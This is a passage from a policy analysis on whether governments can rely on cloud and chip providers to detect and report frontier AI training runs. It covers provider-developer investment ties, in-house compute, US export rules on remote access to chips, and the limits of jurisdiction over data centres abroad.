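Oversight through providers relies on the provider and the AI developer being separate companies with different interests, but at the frontier they often are not. A developer may rent chips from an unrelated company, rent them from a company that owns part of it, or train on its parent company's chips. The closer the tie between the two, the less independent evidence a regulator gets.

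### Stranger, investor or parent

Meta's contracts with the neocloud Nebius come close to an arm's-length arrangement, in which each company looks after its own interests. Nebius mainly sells computing, and it gets paid whether or not Meta's next model succeeds. Both companies have records of how many chips Meta used and for how long. To hide a large training run from a regulator, both would have to falsify those records, and Nebius would be taking a legal risk for another company's model.

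A cloud provider can depend on a developer even when they are separate companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reported a six-year contract between Anthropic and the newly launched Volta. Anthropic is presumably Volta's most important customer by far, so Volta would hesitate to report Anthropic. SpaceX, which also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, has a different conflict of interest because its own AI business competes with Anthropic. It has little reason to protect Anthropic apart from the rental income, but it can see how much computing a competitor is using.

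Amazon and Google are the clearest current example of cloud providers that also invest in a developer. They rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares, which would bring its stake to 23.8%. The shares Amazon took at the IPO carry no votes, which limits its say in how Anthropic is run, but it still benefits financially if Anthropic succeeds.

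*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum sums that Anthropic has promised to pay for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. At the IPO price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth more than $300 billion. That exceeds the $231 billion minimum Anthropic must pay them, even before subtracting their cost of supplying the computing. Anthropic's share price may therefore matter more to them than its payments for computing.

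When the provider has invested in the developer, the two companies still keep separate records, but both gain if the developer moves fast. Heim and colleagues write that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI train mostly on chips that belong to their parent companies. A regulator may therefore have no contract or invoice to request, only the parent's internal record of which team used which machines. The electricity company and the chip supplier are still independent, but they know only how much they delivered. Employees know more, and some might be willing to share what they know.

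### How much frontier computing is in-house?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows the top of each 90% range divided by the bottom, a rough measure of how precisely outsiders can estimate this use.

| Developer | Main source of computing | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top ÷ bottom |
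|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company, plus some rented | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | In-house, mainly the Colossus sites | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

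The three developers with in-house supply had about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100e, or 52%. If the errors all ran in one direction, the share could be as low as 36% or as high as 70%. The figures cover research and inference as well as training, so they don't show that half of all frontier training runs happen in-house. But a rule that applied only to outside customers would miss about half of the computing that frontier developers use.

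Meta also rents computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists contracts with CoreWeave for $14.2 billion, Google for $10 billion and Nebius for $3 billion, all signed in 2025, and a reported $20 billion deal with Oracle. Little of this capacity was running by the end of that year. The median estimate is 91,000 H100 equivalents, about 9% of what Meta's AI lab was using, so a regulator that relied on reports from Meta's cloud providers would have missed most of the lab's computing. Even Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month.

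In-house computing isn't always harder to estimate. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five because nearly all its chips were at two well-documented sites and, in 2025, no other company used them. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they use AI chips for many other purposes. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch AI can say only that DeepMind's share of the total was probably between a third and two thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

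### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies to provide information about three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to share in revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to be the developer's exclusive or preferred supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call "circular spending".

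The staff identified three possible harms to competition. A cloud company might limit the computing available to its partner's rivals. The developer might find it hard to leave because of its contracts and the technical difficulty of moving its work to another cloud. Cloud companies' in-house chips add to the difficulty because, according to the OECD, they have typically been available only through the designer's own cloud. The cloud company might also use what it learns from its partner to build competing products.

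The report does not find that anyone broke the law. It covers only three partnerships, with confidential details removed or combined, and the companies' evidence stops in September 2024. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have also worried that most of the capacity belongs to a few companies that sell AI services themselves. *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), a Copenhagen Economics study that Amazon's cloud division commissioned, reports that they have treated this as a risk to watch.

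The law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* that it expected the Trump administration to keep up the scrutiny, because the Republican commissioners also wanted tougher enforcement against large technology companies.

Developers have started using more suppliers since the FTC collected its evidence. OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX to Amazon and Google. The financial ties have also grown. Google agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the IPO, about four times its total investment at the time of the FTC report. Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the buyers.

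The most interesting finding for oversight is that the agreements give cloud partners data on the developer's finances and the performance of its models, and may allow the companies to place engineers in each other's offices. A provider that has invested in the developer can therefore learn far more about a training run than an ordinary provider could from billing records. It may know whether the developer is training a new model, and perhaps how good the model is, but it also has more to lose from telling a regulator.

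### Can governments rely on companies this powerful?

Critics can object that a scheme like this gives public authority to some of the largest companies in the world. Their worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to supervise it. So far their argument rests mostly on incentives, because governments have little experience of using compute providers this way.

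Large providers could resist regulation. A regulator can threaten to revoke a small company's licence, but revoking Amazon's would also hurt the hospitals and banks that rent ordinary computing from it, so the threat isn't very credible. Heim and colleagues suggest a more believable penalty, making access to the newest AI chips depend on compliance. A company that refused to comply could keep running its existing data centres but would fall behind its competitors.

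Providers could also shape the rules before they take effect. They understand their clusters much better than the regulator does, so it will need their help to decide, for example, how many false alarms a classifier may raise. Microsoft was an early supporter of know-your-customer checks for computing, and Heim and colleagues want providers to play a leading part in writing privacy standards. None of this proves bad faith, and rules written without the industry's help would probably work badly. But companies that help write the rules can leave gaps that suit them, and the most convenient would be an exemption for their own AI teams.

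The objection is strongest when a provider has to enforce rules against a competitor. Suppose the law required Google to suspend any customer it suspected of an undeclared training run. Google could then delay Anthropic's next model because a classifier flagged it, while nobody was running the same classifier on DeepMind. Even without acting dishonestly, Google could clear a rival's paperwork more slowly than its own. The records would also be valuable to Google, since a sudden rise in a customer's chip-hours may reveal, months before the launch, that the customer is training a new model.

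A government could remove most of this power by having a regulator decide whether to stop a run. The provider would report what it measured and carry out the regulator's order, and developers would have a right of appeal. This is slower than letting providers act alone, but a frontier run lasts weeks or months, so there is usually time. The rules would also bar the provider's compliance staff from sharing customer records with its AI teams. Information can still get past such barriers, and a provider needs much of it for billing anyway, so Google or Amazon could still know roughly how much computing Anthropic uses.

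### Duties for a company that supplies itself

Rules for in-house computing would start by treating the company's own AI teams as customers. Google would have to log which chips DeepMind used and for how long, as if it were billing DeepMind, and report any run above the compute threshold.

On its own, this is self-reporting. Someone from outside has to check the log, and public estimates are much too rough for that. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would occupy 290,000 of them, or about 8%. The estimated range for DeepMind's compute is more than 1.5 million H100e wide, so it could conceal five such runs. Satellite images can't verify the log either.

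So inspectors would have to enter the building. They could pick a few weeks at random, read the software logs that show which team had which machines, and compare them with the building's electricity use in those weeks. Because the company controls both the chips and the software, current sensors like those Gargiulo and Kulp tested are more useful here than at a rented site, as long as the regulator controls the sensors.

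Heim and colleagues also propose a scheme to protect whistleblowers. It suits this case well because hiding a run on hundreds of thousands of chips would require many engineers to stay silent, and some of them will later work for competitors. For the longer term, Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and the use of competition law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude.

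Outside evidence is more useful for checking a company's totals. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, then again from its reported spending on cloud services. The results were 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e, close enough to suggest that neither input is badly wrong. The power and spending figures for Anthropic did not match as well. An OpenAI memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the gap, or OpenAI may have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. A regulator with the right to see the invoices could probably settle the question quickly.

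A regulator could also require chip makers to report every large sale to a chip registry, and could then compare those sales with what each provider declares. The registry would have to cover Broadcom as well as Nvidia, because Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom.

Company accounts are a weaker check than they may seem. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Only four of 18 relationships appeared by name in both sides' filings: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. The prospectus doesn't name the cloud company Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

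Such gaps can have innocent causes. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and different accounting rules can give different values. Companies can also black out confidential terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the published contracts omit the price of each block of chips and the units of capacity that unlock Amazon's money. An auditor would want these, among other numbers, to work out how much computing Anthropic has.

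### Would more providers weaken oversight?

Competition authorities generally want more providers, but compute governance relies on there being few. A government that breaks up the market could therefore make it harder for itself to monitor frontier training.

The industry argues that the market already has plenty of providers. Copenhagen Economics found that more than 100 companies offered compute for generative AI, that new specialists were growing quickly, and that rental prices for common GPUs had fallen from a peak of $8 in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. It concluded that intervention might be premature. Its client, Amazon's cloud division, had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although Copenhagen Economics says the findings are its own.

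The count is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many providers could supply a frontier developer. Copenhagen Economics says that it can't tell which of the 100 are real substitutes for one another, and that conditions may differ for pre-training, the most demanding part of building a model. A company that rents out 500 GPUs can compete for a start-up's business but can't supply a developer that needs 290,000. A footnote in the same study cites an estimate that the three largest cloud companies had about 75% of the public cloud market but nearly 96% of new AI projects on the public cloud. The research ended in June 2025, before the shortages of 2026.

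Most of those 100 companies would never matter to a frontier regulator. Going from ten providers to 20 at the scale of 10^27 FLOP would mainly raise the regulator's costs, because it would need about twice as many specialists and would receive twice as many reports. If every provider reported to the same office in the same format, the office could add up a customer's usage across all of them.

A developer could avoid being reported by splitting a training run among providers so that each share stays below the reporting threshold. If each provider had to report any customer that used 10^26 FLOP, hiding a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than ten providers. Few companies have that much capacity today, so this would be very difficult, but it would get easier with each new large provider. The regulator could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which would force the developer to use more than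 100 providers, but it would then receive many more reports about customers who are doing nothing of interest.

More providers would also help in some ways. Developers would have less to fear from a hostile supplier if they had many to choose from, and a provider with many large customers is less dependent on any one of them. Competition policy can also separate companies without adding any data centres. If Google had to run its cloud business independently of DeepMind, DeepMind would become a customer with a contract and a bill, and the regulator would gain a second set of records. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may operate on it. Splitting up Google would be a drastic way to get better records, but it would serve both competition and oversight.

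Oversight could itself reduce competition. Heim and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because the duties would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They are probably right about cost, since even $10 million a year in compliance work would be less than 0.1% of the price of a $12 billion site. Delay could do more harm. Volta had its $10 billion contract within about a week of launching, and if it had needed a licence that took a year to get, Anthropic might well have gone to a company that already had one.

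## Which laws put duties on providers?

No government appears to have enacted the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe. The US Commerce Department came closest in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but it seems never to have issued a final rule. Since November 2026, a different US rule has placed duties on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Most other AI law, in Europe and in the American states, applies to developers.

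### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

The proposal came out of two executive orders with different purposes. Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, then abandoning them before investigators could identify the attackers. The order directed the Commerce Department to require providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computers on which customers run their own software) to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to also report any foreign customer training a very large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

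The Commerce Department's proposal combined the two. An American provider would have had to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account
- verify this information and keep it for two years after the account closed
- make sure that foreign companies reselling its services did the same
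- certify to the department every year that its checks met the rules
- report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that it knew could lead to the training of such a model.

The report on a training run would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the developer's security practices. A provider could have worked out most of this from its billing records but would have had to ask the customer about security.

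Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold with two conditions. The training run had to exceed 10^26 operations, and the cluster had to be in one data centre and have a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A foreign customer could have reached 10^26 operations in 100 days with 29,000 H100s, well below the speed threshold, so the provider would not have had to report the run.

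Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI reports, on 20 January 2025. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still finish the rule requiring identity checks. Even a finished rule would have left out most frontier training, because it covered only foreign customers. Under it, OpenAI could have trained a model of any size on Oracle's chips without Oracle having to report it.

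### Two attempts to cover American customers

Another part of Biden's order did apply at home, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was. Separately, developers had to report their plans for the largest training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect both kinds of report every quarter.

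Because this duty depended on possessing a cluster, it would have covered Google and Meta as well as companies that rent out chips. But it would have given the government a list of clusters, not of the customers using them. The duty lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

California's legislature went further in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and what the computing was for, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

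These duties would have applied to American customers too, which made SB 1047 the closest any legislature has come to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, so the veto is little evidence of whether he would accept checks by cloud companies. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts no duties on cluster operators.

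### How Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

American export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, such as a shipped chip or a downloaded file. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, decided in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this interpretation, the customer receives the results of a calculation but not the chip, so there is no export to license.

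The reading mattered little until the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The same rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau and in the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance confirming that the rule covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

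A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company. The May guidance did not require data centres already renting chips to such customers to stop. The Bureau had warned in 2025 that supplying chips for training models could require a licence if the exporter knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but that warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

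Nobody seems to have published a reliable total of the computing Chinese companies obtained this way. One documented case is fairly small. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. At 2.5 H100 equivalents each, those chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 50 days.

Other arrangements were probably much larger. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal all along, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Epoch AI could not trace the owner of the chips at the DayOne site at Nusajaya, also in Malaysia. A Chinese company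 that rented a quarter of the capacity projected there for October 2026 would have more computing than the largest site Epoch AI tracks in China. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company rents capacity there, but providers had no duty to produce such evidence.

### Congress and the first licence conditions

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to close this gap. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips the same way it controls their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. A related bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. The Commerce Department acted before Congress did.

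In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials decide on licences for exporting certain chips to China. Applicants must show that the buyer checks its customers well enough to prevent unauthorised remote access, and must list remote users with ties to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These know-your-customer duties apply only to companies that want a licence, so a company renting out chips that needed no licence could ignore them.

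### The interim rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a general rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect without waiting for public comments. The agency accepts comments until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

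Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Officials decide on each licence application individually.

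Suppose an exporter sells servers to a data centre in Poland. If the exporter knows that the data centre plans to serve a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence before shipping. If the data centre takes on that customer a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer, and whoever makes the change, such as the data centre's owner or operator, needs the licence. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. The same rules apply if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

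The threshold for "significant" is quite low, at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. About 300 Blackwell chips also reach it. They fill little more than four racks and would cost roughly $20 million at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

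760 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the amount that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 380 times as many chips. The rule will therefore affect many customers who use far less compute than frontier training requires, and a frontier developer would find it hard to stay below the threshold.

A Chinese customer might try to avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of many data centres. The rule adds up chips across "linked" data centres, meaning those that an operator networks to share work as a single system. It isn't clear that this definition would cover sites that belong to unrelated operators and that the customer connected itself. The customer would need about 40 such sites for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider serving customers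 from the embargoed countries on separate equipment, and considers the way the rule adds up sites a key subject for comments.

Data centres that were already serving these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Some presumably relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", so a court may have to decide whether the Bureau could treat the arrangements as violations. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau firmer authority for future cases.

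The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one.

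### What a provider has to check

Providers' main duty is to investigate their customers. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other listed places. A customer registered in Singapore with a Singaporean director may have a parent company in Shenzhen, so a provider has to trace the chain of ownership. This is close to the first step of the scheme Egan and Heim proposed.

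A provider can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. The rule also amends the regulations' record-keeping section, which generally requires companies to keep transaction documents for five years.

Applying the exemption for recommender systems requires knowing how the chips are used as well as who the customer is. Chips used exclusively for commercial recommender systems need no licence under this part of the rule as long as the company meets reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba have obvious uses for these systems, which choose which products or videos to show people.

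The exemption is sensible because a video feed is unlikely to be used as a weapon, but it may be hard to enforce. Recommender systems also need training, so a classifier that only separates training from inference would not show whether a customer was training a recommender or a language model. The tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp do not show that a provider could reliably tell these two apart on a large cluster whose owner was trying to disguise the work. In practice, the provider will probably rely on the customer's word, backed by a contract.

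Except for recommender systems, the licence depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it gets, so a provider has no general duty to find out what the chips are computing. The rule also seems to leave a gap inside the United States. The chips can be in a data centre "wherever located", but a company needs the licence only to export chips, send them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within one. A provider that buys chips in Texas and rents them out there does none of these things, even if the customer is Chinese. The 2024 proposal would have made that provider identify the customer.

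### Laws that apply to developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents from the developer and test the model. The developer's cloud company has no role in checking any of this.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 places further duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither state gives cloud providers a role in checking compliance. If a developer reported 9 × 10^25 operations for a model that took twice as many, its cloud provider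 would probably have the records to disprove the figure but no duty to look at them.

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could also act quickly and directly on developers. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result works like a licensing system.

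Anthropic is a well-known American company, so the government didn't need Amazon or Google to find it or switch anything off. This is a fair argument against building an elaborate system around providers, because a letter to the developer works for a handful of famous developers. The export controls were also surprisingly flexible. People normally use Anthropic's models over a network without receiving the weights, and under the 2009 and 2014 opinions that would not seem to be an export.

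However, the government stepped in after Anthropic had trained the models. By then the weights existed, and someone could have stolen them or Anthropic could have used them internally, whatever happened to the public release. A letter also works only if the government knows which developer to send it to. A provider's report would add most if the government had never heard of the developer, or if the developer was lying about the size of its training run.

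### Does anyone have to report a large run at home?

China doesn't seem to have an equivalent either. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so training a model does not by itself bring an organisation under them.

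Chinese cloud companies face general rules that would help an investigator. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network access and similar services to verify users' real identities, and network operators must keep logs for at least six months. The state also has considerable informal influence over Alibaba, Huawei and the telecoms companies, so officials could probably find out about a large training run by asking, but no published rule appears to require a provider to tell them.

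For environmental reasons, EU energy law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy and water use each year. A site running a 10^25 FLOP training run for 100 days would be large enough to report, but the figures cover the whole site over a year and don't show what each customer did.

No law in force in the United States, the EU or China appears to require a compute provider to report a large domestic training run. If Anthropic did a run of 10^27 FLOP at Amazon's site in Indiana, the November rule wouldn't apply, because the developer and the data centre are both American. California's law would put duties on Anthropic, and so would the EU's if Anthropic offered the model in Europe, but neither would put any on Amazon. If Google did a run of the same size on its own chips, nobody outside Google would have to report it either.

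A government agency could still demand Amazon's records with a subpoena or a court order. It would have to suspect something first, and at present it would learn about the run from Anthropic, the press or someone who worked on it.

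## Can governments check providers in other countries?

A court order for records from Amazon's data centre in Indiana would work because the building and the company are both in the United States. When a data centre is abroad, a government may have power over only the building or only the company. The American government has power over neither when a Chinese company runs a data centre in China.

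### The building and the head office

The government of the country where a data centre stands has the most direct power over it. Its officials can enter the building, seize equipment or order the utility to cut off the electricity. The government of the country where the provider is headquartered can't do these things, but it can order the provider's managers to hand over records from any site they control, and fine the provider if they refuse.

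In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins consider a government's power over data centres on its own territory more dependable than its power over those abroad. A government can write a law that covers machines in another country, but enforcing it is difficult and the host country may object. If the US government ordered Microsoft to report on a customer at a data centre in Malaysia, and Malaysian law forbade Microsoft to share the records, Microsoft would have to break one country's law.

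Having data centres matters most to governments with no other way to influence AI companies. The United States has jurisdiction over many of the leading developers, and the EU has a market they want to sell in. A country with neither advantage could still set conditions for training inside its borders, provided it has data centres where developers would want to train models.

### Which countries have suitable chips

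Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to find out which countries have such data centres. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent and listed every cloud region (a group of connected data centres that customers can choose by location). They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of those regions, 101 offered at least one of the five Nvidia GPUs that mattered most for AI. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22.

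The United States had much better chips, however. Eight American regions offered the H100, then the newest, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions with GPUs offered the V100, which dates from 2017, and nine offered the A100 from 2020. If the A100 is the oldest chip that counts as suitable for training, the countries fall into three groups:

| Group | Best GPU on offer, October 2023 | Countries | Examples |
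|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute North", suited to training | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, Britain |
| "Compute South", suited mainly to inference | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| "Compute Desert" | None | 9, plus every country with no cloud region | United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Norway, Poland |

The census counts regions, so a region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would or could tell them how many GPUs a region had. The experts agreed, though, that American regions probably had more GPUs of each type. The census leaves out Google's TPUs and all private clusters, so xAI's sites would not have appeared.

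No newer count by country seems to exist, but individual sites show how much has changed. In 2023, none of the three cloud regions in the Emirates offered these GPUs, but G42's new site there has 253,000 H100e. Malaysia offered only V100s then and now has the DayOne site, with 473 MW of IT power. The United States has also pulled much further ahead of China in computing at the largest sites. The six American companies able to do a 10^27 FLOP run have about 5.5 million H100e at their largest sites, while the three Chinese companies in the same comparison have about 220,000. This 25-to-one ratio probably overstates the gap in total computing, since Epoch AI has searched hardest for American sites and Chinese companies may spread their chips across smaller sites.

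### American companies in the Gulf

Power over G42's site, for example, is divided between the Emirati and US governments. The land and the company are Emirati, the main customer is OpenAI, and the chips are almost certainly an American design. Only the Emirati government can send inspectors without anyone's permission. The US government can question OpenAI about its training runs and refuse to license more chips if G42 won't cooperate, but it has no comparable way to learn what G42's other customers are doing.

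Refusing to ship more chips is a strong threat while a site is growing. G42 plans to have about 2 million H100e by January 2028, roughly eight times what it has now, so it would lose a great deal if shipments stopped. The threat weakens once the chips are installed, because the US government can't switch them off, but G42 would still eventually need newer ones.

If an American company owned the site, the US government could also demand the records from the company's head office. The Emirates would still control the building and could refuse entry to American inspectors. The two governments would do better to agree on inspections before the chips arrive than to argue over whose law applies. The duties that California and the EU place on developers depend much less on where the data centre is.

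### China's computing gap

China is the main country beyond the US government's reach. Chinese companies own the large sites there, and some of those sites use Chinese chips, so the US can't even threaten to cut off their chip supply.

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is the best-documented example. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $6.4 billion. Construction began in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100 equivalents, and by August 2026 the site had 81,000. That is between 5% and 6% of the computing power of Colossus 2, based on Epoch AI's corrected estimate for Colossus 2. A training run of 10^27 FLOP at Horinger would take almost a year at 40% utilisation. The site should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, half the number needed to finish that run in 100 days.

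The gap starts with chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's partly because American controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, up to 384 in one high-speed system compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks, but that uses more electricity.

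Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory from abroad, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. Half of this year's chips use slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the stage of inference that reads a user's prompt. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but by then Huawei's slower chips will limit it more than memory does.

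Software widens the gap in practice. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), Huawei's programming tools are unstable and poorly documented, so many Chinese teams use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in the paper's sample, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western hardware.

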